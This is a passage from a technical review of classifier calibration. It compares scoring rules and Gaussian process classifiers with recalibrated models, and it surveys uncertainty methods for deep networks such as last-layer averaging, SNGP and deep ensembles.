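If the model is calibrated, the errors average 0 at every stated probability, and so do the products. If the model overstates the risk by 0.07 for both neighbours, the product of their errors averages 0.0049, which is D's reliability term. Chance errors no longer add up, because they are as likely to make a product negative as positive. The average value of this measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and falls well below it only if the true frequency varies erratically with the stated probability. The estimate can still be noisy: with 10,000 cases, the general guarantee is only that it will be within about 0.03 of its average 95% of the time, though typical errors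 are much smaller.

The calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the expected loss. For D, this is 0.0049 in Brier score and 0.053 in log loss. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by fitting a recalibration map on part of the test data and measuring the improvement on the rest. No fitted map can lower the expected loss more than the best possible one, so the estimate is, on average, at most the true calibration error.

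Berta and colleagues' main advance is to extend this idea to the average absolute gap, which the ECE is supposed to measure. For each held-out case, the fitted map only has to determine whether the stated probability p is too high or too low. The case contributes p − y if p is too high and y − p if it is too low. For D's high-risk patients, the average contribution is 0.97 − 0.9 = 0.07, which is the correct gap. The ordinary ECE is biased upward because it uses the same outcomes to determine the direction of each gap and to measure its size. Knowing the direction also lets them separate overconfidence from underconfidence. On tasks with a known calibration error, their method was among the most accurate of 17 for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two.

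### Which score to use

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Better estimates of calibration therefore don't settle whether to rank models by Brier score or log loss. Forecasting platforms also differ in which they use, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus using log loss.

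One argument for log loss is that it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. With two classes this is true of every score, since one probability determines the other. With three classes, A, B and C, if the true class is A, forecasts of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same log loss, but their Brier scores, summed over the classes, are 0.32 and 0.24. Supporters of locality see no reason to judge a forecaster by how she divided probability among the classes that didn't occur.

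But sometimes that division matters. If the classes are stages of a cancer and the patient is at stage 1, it is worse to put the remaining 0.4 on stage 3 than on stage 2. Neither log loss nor the Brier score reflects this. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the true class, and extends the idea to classes with other kinds of relationships.

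Bickel, in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007), also favoured log loss, partly because in many situations it gives risk-averse forecasters less reason to misstate their beliefs. Machete objects that this conclusion depends on a particular form of utility function. The argument is also less relevant to a classifier, which has no stake in its score.

Merkle and Steyvers cite Johnstone in defense of the unlimited penalty and Selten against it. Johnstone compares log loss to the fortunes of a gambler who divides his wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probability he assigns each one. If he bets nothing on the outcome that occurs, he loses everything and can't recover through later bets. Selten considers it a flaw that one wrong forecast made with certainty can outweigh any number of good ones. Which view is right depends on whether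 such a mistake would be equally disastrous when the classifier is used.

Merkle and Steyvers therefore recommend choosing a score based on how harmful each kind of error would be. They use a family of scores that weight each threshold t by t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and α = β = 0 gives log loss. If a missed event is much worse than a false alarm, α should be smaller than β, which puts more weight on low thresholds.

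This choice can weaken the familiar result that an average forecast beats most individual forecasters. By Brier score, the average forecast of the website's users beat 519 of 624 individuals. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some of the upheavals that did occur.

Merkle and Steyvers suggest setting the ratio α/(α + β) to the relative harm of a false alarm, and found that rankings then varied little unless this value was extreme. But the Brier score and log loss both treat the two kinds of error equally, and they gave very different rankings of the ten forecasters. So one also has to decide how much weight to give very high and very low thresholds.

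Machete chooses a scoring rule by the harm each kind of error would do. He recommends log loss if underestimating the chance of a drought would lead water companies to waste water, and the spherical score if exaggerating the chance of extreme inflation would cause panic buying.

When the costs are known, this approach seems right. But many models serve users with different costs, and for those models reporting both the Brier score and log loss is better. *RCProb* recommends adding a calibration measure, because neither a score nor a calibration error is enough alone. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) proposes three plots: an isotonic reliability diagram for calibration, a curve of true against false positive rates for discrimination, and a Murphy diagram for the value of the predictions across decisions.

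Reports should also include the uncertainty in the score differences between models. Serafini and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the difference and prefer neither model if it contains 0. Detecting the expected difference between D and E takes about 1,700 patients with log loss but about 14,000 with the Brier score.

If one model has a better Brier score than another but a worse log loss, its most confident mistakes are the first thing to examine. They may come from wrong labels, a few inputs unlike the training data, or general overconfidence. Recalibrating both models on held-out data and scoring them again helps distinguish these causes, because recalibration mostly removes general overconfidence but not the other two.

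## Are Gaussian process classifiers better calibrated than recalibrated models in practice?

Few studies have tested this directly by training a Gaussian process classifier and a recalibrated model on the same cases and comparing their probabilities on new ones. Those studies found no consistent difference in calibration when the new cases resembled the training data. The methods behave very differently far from the training data, but the Gaussian process classifier is usually cautious there, which does not make it well calibrated.

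### Six small data sets

In 2005, Kuss and Rasmussen compared Gaussian process classifiers with support vector machines whose scores they converted to probabilities by Platt scaling. Both methods used a radial basis function kernel. They split each of six data sets into ten parts and predicted the labels in each part with models trained on the other nine. They chose the Gaussian process hyperparameters by marginal likelihood, and the support vector machine's settings and Platt map by cross-validation within the nine training parts.

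They scored the predicted probabilities by how much information these give about the labels, in bits. The score is negative log loss in base 2, shifted so that always predicting the base rate scores about 0. With two equally common classes, a perfect forecaster scores 1. In the table, EP means expectation propagation and SVM means the support vector machine with Platt scaling.

| Data set | Cases | Measurements per case | Error, EP | Error, SVM | Information, Laplace | Information, EP | Information, SVM |
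|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs (sex) | 200 | 7 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.908 | 0.047 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 8 | 22.6% | 23.0% | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 683 | 9 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 351 | 34 | 8.0% | 5.7% | 0.591 | 0.661 | 0.681 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 13.9% | 11.1% | 0.439 | 0.537 | 0.567 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 1,540 | 256 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.849 | 0.902 | 0.918 |

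The Gaussian process classifier with expectation propagation scored better on three data sets, and the support vector machine scored better on the other three. The gaps were at most 0.03 bits, except on the crabs data. The support vector machine also made fewer errors on the three data sets where it scored better, so its advantage there may come from separating the classes better rather than from better calibration. The Gaussian process classifier scored better where the error rates were almost equal. This is only weak evidence of better calibration, because the differences on the Pima and Wisconsin data are tiny.

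The crab data set is the exception. Both methods misclassified four crabs (2%), but the support vector machine's probabilities were hardly more informative than the base rate. If the four errors account for nearly all of its loss, each contributes about 48 bits, which means the support vector machine gave the true sex a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that a Platt map can be poor if the held-out cases contain too few errors. Temperature scaling fails in the same way when a network classifies every held-out case correctly.

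Simply keeping every probability at or above 0.001 would have prevented most of the damage to the support vector machine's score. The penalty for an error would have been at most 10 bits, and the score would have been roughly 0.8. This is still below the 0.908 of expectation propagation, which needed no such limit.

### Caution from the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation had a lower score than expectation propagation on all six data sets. Kuss and Rasmussen checked both against Markov chain Monte Carlo on the Ionosphere data and the handwritten digits. Expectation propagation agreed closely with Monte Carlo, while the Laplace approximation gave probabilities that were too close to 0.5. For one of the training digits, the Laplace approximation gave one class a probability of about 18%, while expectation propagation gave it less than 0.1%, in line with the Monte Carlo samples.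 The two approximations were similar when the output variance was below about 1. Kuss and Rasmussen advise against the Laplace approximation when the probabilities matter.

Kuss and Rasmussen also found that the hidden values from the two approximations were roughly proportional on the digits. A single scaling factor, which they did not try, might therefore correct much of the excess caution, so a Gaussian process classifier could also benefit from recalibration.

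*Probabilistic predictions with Gaussian process classification (GPC)*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows how the approximation can interfere with the choice of hyperparameters. The data are 50 numbers between 0 and 5, with class 1 above 2.5 and class 0 below. Optimising the hyperparameters improved the log marginal likelihood from −17.6 to −3.9 but worsened the log loss from 0.214 to 0.319. The page describes this as the loss on test data, but its code calculates it on the 50 training points. Accuracy was 100% in both cases.

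The page attributes the problem to the Laplace approximation, and the numbers support this explanation. The optimised classifier's log marginal likelihood of −3.9 means that it typically gives the right class a probability of about 0.93 when predicting each label from the earlier ones. But after training on all 50 labels, it typically gave those same labels a probability of only 0.73. Training on more of such clean data should have raised these probabilities, and with the original hyperparameters it did, from 0.70 to 0.81.

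### Larger data sets

Milios and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no empirical studies of the calibration of Gaussian process classifiers. They tested four methods on nine data sets with between 10,980 and four million training cases and up to 26 classes:

- a standard Gaussian process classifier with variational inference and inducing points
- their own method, which turns the labels into regression targets with the help of Dirichlet distributions
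- Gaussian process regression on labels coded as 0 and 1, followed by Platt scaling
- kernel ridge regression, a non-Bayesian relative of Gaussian process regression, also followed by Platt scaling.

They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data, or five for the two largest data sets, and compared error rates, log loss and ECE. The standard Gaussian process classifier tended to do better than Gaussian process regression with Platt scaling. The Dirichlet method usually fell between the two, though on some data sets it classified more accurately than the standard classifier.

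However, Platt scaling also improved the calibration of Gaussian process regression. Before scaling, its reliability curves on the two-class data sets were S-shaped, a sign of underconfidence. Afterwards, they were close to the diagonal, as were those of the standard classifier and the Dirichlet method. The experiments therefore show that Gaussian process classifiers can be well calibrated without recalibration, but they do not show that recalibrated models are badly calibrated.

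The recalibrated models were also at a disadvantage because they fitted the labels by least squares, which is poorly suited to classification, and had to reserve 20% of the training data for Platt scaling. A logistic regression or a neural network with temperature scaling would have been a stronger baseline.

A simulation in the same paper gives clearer support for averaging. Milios and colleagues chose a function for the true class probabilities, drew 1,000 training sets at each of several sizes, and measured how close each method's predictions came to the function. As the training sets grew, the Gaussian process classifier approached the function faster than a maximum-likelihood classifier did, and its predictions varied less between training sets. But the maximum-likelihood classifier was not recalibrated, so the simulation tests averaging and regularization only against an uncorrected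 model.

More recent studies have mostly compared Gaussian process classifiers with methods other than Platt or temperature scaling. For example, Williams and colleagues compared their 2026 method with four other kinds of Gaussian process classifier. With inducing points, their method performed about as well as the Dirichlet method and was sometimes slightly better calibrated. Johnson and colleagues compared the accuracy and ECE of Gaussian processes and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data.

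### A theoretical comparison

*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) compared temperature scaling with Bayesian averaging in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each case has d independent normal measurements and a label generated by a noisy logistic model. The classifier turns the measurements into p random features, each a random weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, and learns one weight per feature from n training cases.

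The Bayesian version puts a normal prior on the weights, chooses the prior's variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, and averages its predictions over the posterior. Clarté and colleagues call this empirical Bayes. The model is a Gaussian process classifier with a logistic link, because a sum of fixed features with normally distributed weights is a Gaussian process.

They calculated how each method behaves when n, p and d are all very large, with two training cases per measurement. The labels were so noisy that even someone who knew the true probabilities would misclassify 33% of cases. Logistic regression with almost no regularization was overconfident, especially when it had just enough features to separate the training classes. A predicted probability of 0.75 then corresponded to a frequency of only 0.5. Tuning the regularization for accuracy reduced the error rate but left the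 classifier overconfident.

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of this overconfidence, leaving a calibration error of around 0.001 at a stated probability of 0.75. Empirical Bayes was still slightly better calibrated, but the difference would not matter in most applications. Clarté and colleagues preferred to tune the regularization for accuracy and then apply temperature scaling. This gave the lowest error rate among the practical methods, was very well calibrated and took less computation than averaging.

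The Laplace approximation was unreliable in this setting too. It always lowers the confidence of the best-fitting classifier, by an amount that depends on the sample size and noise. This helped when the classifier was overconfident but made a well-calibrated classifier underconfident.

Temperature scaling does so well here partly because the setting removes the main advantage of averaging. In the limit that Clarté and colleagues study, the posterior variance of the hidden function is the same for every new case. Averaging then converts every mean score to a probability with the same function, as recalibration does. A Gaussian process classifier can do more than recalibration when some new cases resemble many training cases and others resemble few, but this model has no such differences.

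### Buckling columns

*Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune, 2022) uses simulated columns, each with 16 stiffness values along its length. The task is to predict whether a column will stay stable under compression. In the three data sets, each stiffness value can be one of two numbers, one of three, or any number in a range, respectively.

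With 10,000 training columns, a Gaussian process classifier, a support vector machine with Platt scaling and the average of ten neural networks had similar error rates and ECEs. The individual networks varied widely in ECE and tended to be worse calibrated. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also trained the methods on smaller samples, starting from 200 columns, and found that more data reduced the error rate and ECE of the Gaussian process classifier, the support vector machine and the averaged network.

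These data have no label noise, because a simulation always gives the same result for the same column. A probability of 0.7 can therefore only reflect uncertainty about where the boundary between stable and unstable columns lies. Platt scaling did about as well as averaging over functions, although averaging might be expected to have its greatest advantage on data like these. However, the Gaussian process classifier came from scikit-learn, which uses the Laplace approximation, and a better approximation might have improved its probabilities.

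Temperature scaling improved the neural networks' calibration less than it had in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tested it on these data sets and four others, and found that its benefits were small and inconsistent. Temperature scaling slightly increased the ECE of individual networks that predicted which pixels in an image of a material would crack. These networks were not trained to minimise log loss, and only 2.9% of the pixels were damaged, so the result may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

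### Data with known probabilities

All of the experiments on real data have to estimate calibration from a limited number of labels. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided this problem by generating data from known distributions, so they could compare each stated probability with the true one. They tested six methods:

- an ensemble, the average of 20 separately trained neural networks
- an ensemble with conflictual loss, which pushes different networks towards different classes
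- evidential deep learning, in which a network predicts a distribution over the class probabilities
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages the predictions from 200 passes
- a Gaussian process classifier with a radial basis function kernel
- a Dirichlet process mixture model, which describes the inputs and classes together as a mixture of simple distributions.

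None of the six included recalibration, so the study shows how Gaussian process classifiers behave but does not directly compare them with recalibrated models.

Each case is a point in the plane, and the two classes are equally common. The point's direction from the origin is random and does not depend on its class. Its distance from the origin, r, has a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, with different parameters for the two classes. The classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would misclassify about a quarter of the cases. Grefsrud and colleagues made two main data sets, A and B, trained each method on 250 to 10,000 points, and tested it on 10,000 more.

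All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where there were many training points, up to a distance of about 30 in A and 20 in B. Their probabilities moved closer to the true ones as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues calculated five measures, including the ECE, log loss and the average divergence from the true probabilities. The measures were noisy and did not always rank the methods in the same order. Across the full test set, the Gaussian process classifier scored relatively well on A and relatively badly on B.

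The Gaussian process classifier's predictions at larger distances probably explain part of this reversal. In the outer part of B, one class is much more common than the other, but the classifier gave probabilities too close to 0.5. Only about one test point in twenty lies there, so these errors have a limited effect on the overall scores.

### Far from the training points

Grefsrud and colleagues then tested the methods on points at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, well beyond almost all the training data. The Gaussian process classifier gave probabilities of about 0.5, regardless of training set size. Nearly all the neural networks, which used ReLUs, gave one class a probability close to 1. Evidential deep learning was less extreme on A, where it gave noisy estimates around 0.9.

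The true probability at these distances is also close to 0 or 1. A gamma distribution with shape k and scale s has a density proportional to r^(k−1) · exp(−r/s). Since the classes are equally common, the odds of class 2 against class 1 at distance r are

C · r^(k₂−k₁) · exp(r(1/s₁ − 1/s₂)),

where C is a constant. If the scales differ, the exponential eventually outweighs the power of r, and the class with the larger scale becomes almost certain. If the scales are equal but the shapes differ, the power of r makes the class with the larger shape almost certain, though more slowly. Either way, 0.5 is the wrong probability far from the origin. The Gaussian process classifier was cautious there, but it wasn't calibrated.

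Whether the networks favoured the right class depends on the shape and scale parameters, which the paper probably has the wrong way round. It gives them as (5, 2) and (3, 6) for the two classes in A and (3, 2) and (3, 4) for those in B, and describes the first number as the shape and the second as the scale. If that were correct, the networks' near-certainty would be right on both data sets, but the best possible accuracy would be 70.8% on A and 72.0% on B. The paper reports 73.8% and 73.9% on 5,000 validation points, and chance is very unlikely to produce such large differences. If the first number is the scale and the second the shape, the best possible accuracies become 74.0% and 73.5%, which fit the reported results well.

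On this reading, the networks' predictions were right on B and wrong on A. In B, the odds of class 2 are r²/54, so its probability is 0.88 at a distance of 20 and 0.995 at a distance of 100. In A, the odds are about r⁴ · exp(−2r/15)/3,500. The probability of class 2 rises to 0.81 at a distance of 30, then falls to 0.5 at about 63 and to 0.04 at 100. A training set of 10,000 points would usually contain none beyond 63, so the networks had almost no data showing the reversal. They extended the earlier trend and gave class 2 a probability close to 1.

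This also explains why the networks first underestimated and then overestimated the probability of one class in the outer part of A, and why their most confident predictions were overconfident on A but not on B. The paper calls that class "class 1", though its parameters are those of class 2. If the printed parameters are correct after all, the networks were right on both data sets, but still by luck, since nothing in their training data showed that the trend would continue.

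The two kinds of error differ greatly in log loss. If a network gives class 2 a probability of 0.9999 at a point at a distance of 100, its expected log loss with the swapped parameters is 0.05 on B and 8.8 on A. A probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 on both. In general, 0.9999 has a lower expected log loss than 0.5 only if the favoured class occurs more than about 92% of the time. A classifier that returns to 0.5 has a somewhat higher log loss when the trend continues, but it avoids a much larger loss when the trend reverses.

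Grefsrud and colleagues varied size, learning rate and regularization, but this didn't reliably lower the networks' confidence far from the data. The networks that gave moderate probabilities there were mainly ones that also performed badly near the data. The mixture model gave probabilities of about 0.5 after training on few points, but these moved towards 1 as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that a numerical problem causes this, because the model divides one extremely small density by another.

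### When Gaussian process classifiers fail

Grefsrud and colleagues also measured the uncertainty in each method's predicted probability, using the standard deviation of the probability across plausible functions. Far from the data, the Gaussian process classifier's uncertainty was high, as it should be, but it fell as the training set grew, even though none of the new points were nearby. This happened because the classifier fits its output variance to the training data and then applies it everywhere. The fitted value for A fell from 1.97 with 250 points to 1.09 with 10,000.

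In an extreme case, this removed almost all the uncertainty. Grefsrud and colleagues generated both classes from the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. As the training set grew, the fitted output variance quickly approached zero. The classifier still gave the right probability, but its uncertainty was close to zero even where it had no data, because the fitted model extended the lack of a pattern near the origin to all inputs.

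Maximising the marginal likelihood encourages this behaviour. If the labels are coin tosses, a prior that lets the hidden function vary will usually predict them worse than one that fixes it at 0, so the optimiser reduces the output variance. Averaging over several plausible output variances would preserve some uncertainty. The mixture model, whose prior for the class probability does not depend on such a fitted value, remained uncertain far from the data in this experiment.

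A wrong length-scale can make a Gaussian process classifier's probabilities overconfident. Suppose that the classifier uses a probit link and an output variance of 4, and that we know from a large group of patients with almost identical measurements that the hidden function is 2.5 there, so 99.4% of such patients are ill. A new patient is three true length-scales away. With the right kernel, the predicted risk is 0.505, because the group provides almost no information about this patient. If the classifier's length-scale is three times too long, it predicts 0.79. Averaged over functions drawn from the true prior that equal 2.5 at the group's measurements, only 50.5% of patients at that distance would be ill.

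A length-scale that is too short causes the opposite error. If the new patient is one true length-scale from the group, the right prediction is 0.79, but a classifier whose length-scale is a third of the true one predicts 0.505. Averaging over functions can't correct either error, because every function in the average comes from the same wrong prior. Held-out data can reveal these errors if they include enough patients at these distances, and recalibration can then correct them on average.

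High-dimensional inputs make it harder for the kernel to distinguish similar cases from dissimilar ones. Suppose each patient has 256 independent measurements with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two patients averages 512, with a standard deviation of only 45. With a length-scale of 16, the correlation between their hidden values is between about 0.31 and 0.44 for 95% of pairs, so nearly all pairs count as moderately similar. With a length-scale of 4, the typical correlation is about 0.0000001, so one patient's label gives practically no information about another's.

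Real measurements are rarely independent, which reduces this problem. The handwritten digits in Kuss and Rasmussen's experiment had 256 pixels each, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the images differ in far fewer ways than the number of pixels suggests. The Gaussian process classifier misclassified only 2.2% of the digits. The support vector machine did slightly better on all three of their data sets with more than 30 measurements per example, but it used the same type of kernel, so the number of measurements doesn't by itself explain the difference.

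### Choosing between the two approaches

A Gaussian process classifier is most attractive when labelled cases are scarce and each has only a few informative measurements. Suppose a hospital has 300 patients and sets aside 60 of them for recalibration. If its model is right 95% of the time, it will make only about three errors on them. A Platt map or temperature fitted to so few errors can be badly wrong, as it was for the crabs. The hospital could instead train a Gaussian process classifier on all 300 patients, although its hyperparameters are also less reliable with so little data. The hospital should use expectation propagation or Monte Carlo sampling if it can, because the Laplace approximation can lose much of the benefit.

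With 100,000 patients, setting aside 5,000 for recalibration does little harm to training, and those 5,000 will usually contain enough errors to fit a recalibration map with one or two parameters. An exact Gaussian process calculation is impractical with that many patients, and approximating it with inducing points adds another source of error. If future patients will resemble the current ones, a recalibrated model is likely to be about as well calibrated as a Gaussian process classifier and to need much less computation. It is also the better choice if it separates the classes more accurately, since recalibration keeps that advantage.

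A Gaussian process classifier whose kernel decays with distance is the safer choice when some future inputs may be unlike the training data, unless there are good reasons to expect the trend in the data to continue. A hospital that uses a Gaussian process classifier can also recalibrate it on held-out patients. This would correct average errors from the approximation or the hyperparameters, while still letting the classifier's confidence depend on how much relevant training data there is for each patient.

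## Can large neural networks be given the same kind of uncertainty?

Most of the experiments in the previous section used tables of measurements, simulated data or small images of digits, but developers use deep networks for photographs and text. Most attempts to give these networks the uncertainty of a Gaussian process keep the network and change how it turns features into probabilities.

### Why Gaussian processes have not replaced deep networks

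One obstacle is the computation and memory required. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so the covariance matrix of an exact Gaussian process would have 1.7 trillion entries.

Inducing points reduce the computation, but a radial basis function kernel on raw pixels is still a poor measure of similarity because it compares two images position by position. Suppose an image has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. Moving the stripes one pixel to the right changes every pixel by 1, while replacing the image with plain grey changes every pixel by only 0.5. The kernel therefore treats the grey image as more similar to the original than the shifted stripes are. Similarly, a kernel that compares texts by the words they share would treat "The scan shows a tumour" and "The scan shows no tumour" as nearly the same, although they have opposite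 meanings.

Deep networks learn features that allow better comparisons between inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) note in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a Gaussian process usually needs such features to handle high-dimensional data.

### Averaging over the last layer

The last layer of a two-class network is a logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the earlier layers fixed and average only over the weights of the last one. They use the Laplace approximation, which gives these weights a normal distribution centred on their trained values. With a single feature φ and a weight with mean μ and variance Σ, the averaged probability is approximately σ(z), where

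z = μφ / √(1 + (π/8)φ²Σ).

If μ = 2 and Σ = 1, the confidence is 0.845 at φ = 1 and 0.959 at φ = 10, and it never exceeds 0.961. Without averaging, it would approach 1. Averaging prevents this because, as with the linear kernel, the standard deviation of the logit grows as fast as its mean.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general version for two-class ReLU networks, which approach certainty far from the data if they use a single setting of the weights. With averaging, the confidence far out is at most

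σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ)),

where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. This bound is below 1, but it can be far above 0.5. If Σ in the example were 0.01, as it might be with much more training data, the limit would differ from 1 by only about one part in 10¹⁴.

The variance also depends on the prior, which Kristiadi and colleagues chose partly by looking for low confidence on noise images. They then tested the networks on noise images with all pixel values multiplied by 100. On four two-class problems, average confidence on this noise was 96% to 100% with temperature scaling and 51% to 68% with last-layer averaging. Tuning the prior on noise must have helped, and it probably made the networks too cautious on ordinary images. For two similar handwritten digits from MNIST, averaging lowered the confidence on ordinary test images from 99.9% to 79.4%. With temperature scaling,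 which fits confidence to the labels, it was 100%.

The theorem covers only two-class problems, and the method failed in one test with more classes. A network trained on all ten MNIST digits was still 99.9% confident on noise multiplied by 2,000, although a CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell to 17%.

The method needs little extra computation and works on a network that is already trained. For a CIFAR-10 network, computing the distribution of the weights took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. With two classes, the formula leaves every predicted class unchanged, because z has the same sign as μφ.

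### Making the variance grow faster

The confidence returns to 0.5 only if the standard deviation of the logit grows faster than its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding an independent Gaussian process with a mean of 0 to the logit. This process combines infinitely many ReLU features that start at regular intervals along each input axis, each with its own random weight. The further an input is from the origin, the more features contribute to the variance there. In one dimension, the variance at a distance x from the origin is τx³/3, where τ sets its scale.

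Suppose that the feature in the example is the input itself, so φ = x, and that τ = 0.03. The confidence is then:

| x | One fitted weight | Average over the weight | Average plus Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.724 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.579 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove, using similar approximations, that with K classes every probability tends to 1/K. The added process has almost no variance near the training data if the data are centred on the origin, so a developer can add it to a trained network. For the same reason, it has little effect at moderate distances. They therefore also apply it to the network's hidden features, because an unfamiliar image may be further from the training images in those features than in pixels.

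They then used the networks' confidence to detect images from unrelated collections, at a true positive rate of 95%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 34.9% with temperature scaling, 29.8% with last-layer averaging and 24.2% with the added Gaussian process. They had tuned the Gaussian process on artificial noise images, which slightly worsened the ECE on ordinary images. Tuning it on real photographs from another collection improved detection further but also worsened the ECE further.

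Equal probabilities far from the data can be wrong, as they were in the synthetic-data study by Grefsrud and colleagues. Liu and colleagues justify using them even so, by showing that the best worst-case strategy is to trust the model on familiar inputs and give all classes equal probabilities on unfamiliar ones. With two classes, if nothing is known about an unfamiliar input, the worst-case Brier score of a forecast p is the larger of p² and (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.5. To follow this strategy, a network has to recognise how far an input is from its training data.

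### A Gaussian process on learned features

Liu and colleagues replace the last layer of a network with a Gaussian process that has a radial basis function kernel. To reduce computation, they approximate the kernel with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features and use the Laplace approximation for the weights on these functions.

This isn't enough, because the earlier layers may give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. The networks they use consist of blocks that turn x into x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs x and x′, with α below 1, then

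‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖,

so the block cannot merge different inputs. Liu and colleagues enforce such a limit with spectral normalization, which shrinks a weight matrix whenever it could stretch a vector by too much. They call the whole method SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process.

The guarantee is loose for deep networks. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the network could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it to 58 times that size. The network needs some freedom to change distances because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, but with bounds this loose, only experiments can show whether the learned distances are useful.

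Liu and colleagues tested a 28-layer Wide ResNet on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble in the last row averages ten separately trained networks.

| Method | ECE, ordinary | ECE, corrupted | Log loss, ordinary | Log loss, corrupted | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 1.059 | 3.91 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.221 | 1.380 | 5.58 |
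| SNGP | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.138 | 0.935 | 6.25 |
| Ensemble | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.815 | 38.10 |

Adding the Gaussian process layer alone made every score worse than the single network's. SNGP, which adds spectral normalization as well, came close to the ensemble's scores in about a sixth of the running time. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP had a lower ECE than the ensemble (0.117 against 0.138) but a higher log loss (2.626 against 2.281), so which method did better again depends on the measure. SNGP also came close to the ensemble when both used BERT, an older language model, to sort users' requests to a chatbot. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, so it doesn't show that SNGP beats a recalibrated network.

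*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports that the benefits of SNGP add to those of ensembles, so developers can use both.

### Deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. Developers train each network in the usual way, without a prior over its weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian networks in benchmarks.

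The usual explanation is that separate training runs end at very different weight settings, with poor settings in between. Many Bayesian approximations explore only the area around one good setting, so they miss much of the disagreement between functions that fit the data.

Ensembles do not automatically become less confident far from the training data. If seven of ten networks give class A a probability of 1 and the other three give class B a probability of 1, the ensemble gives A a probability of 0.7. But if all ten extend the same trend beyond the data, their average is as overconfident as each of them. In Liu and colleagues' tests with points in a plane, the ensemble made confident predictions for points far from all the training data.

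Gillis and Trappenberg add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. An ensemble of five networks, a common size, also takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network. Versions that need less compute share most of their weights between members, which limits how much the members can disagree. A recent study found that the members of a BatchEnsemble, which differ only by simple rescalings of shared weights, compute nearly identical functions.

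### Bayesian networks that stay confident

*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) compared a Gaussian process with Monte Carlo dropout and with Bayesian neural networks, which average over the weights of all layers. The training data were two clusters of points in a plane. The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters, while the other methods were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

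They repeated the comparison with images of the digits 0 and 1, written as lists of pixel values **x₀** and **x₁**, and tested the methods on the combinations t**x₁** + (1 − t)**x₀**. All methods were uncertain around t = 0.5, halfway between the digits. When t was below 0 or above 1, which exaggerates the differences between the two images, only the Gaussian process was uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout did detect some other unfamiliar inputs, such as the digits 2 to 9.

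One of the Bayesian networks used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is usually more accurate than variational inference, so a poor approximation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result fits the analysis of last-layer averaging, which found that averaging lowers the confidence only to some limit if every plausible function keeps growing away from the data. The Gaussian process can also fail if its kernel overestimates similarity.

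### The cold posterior effect

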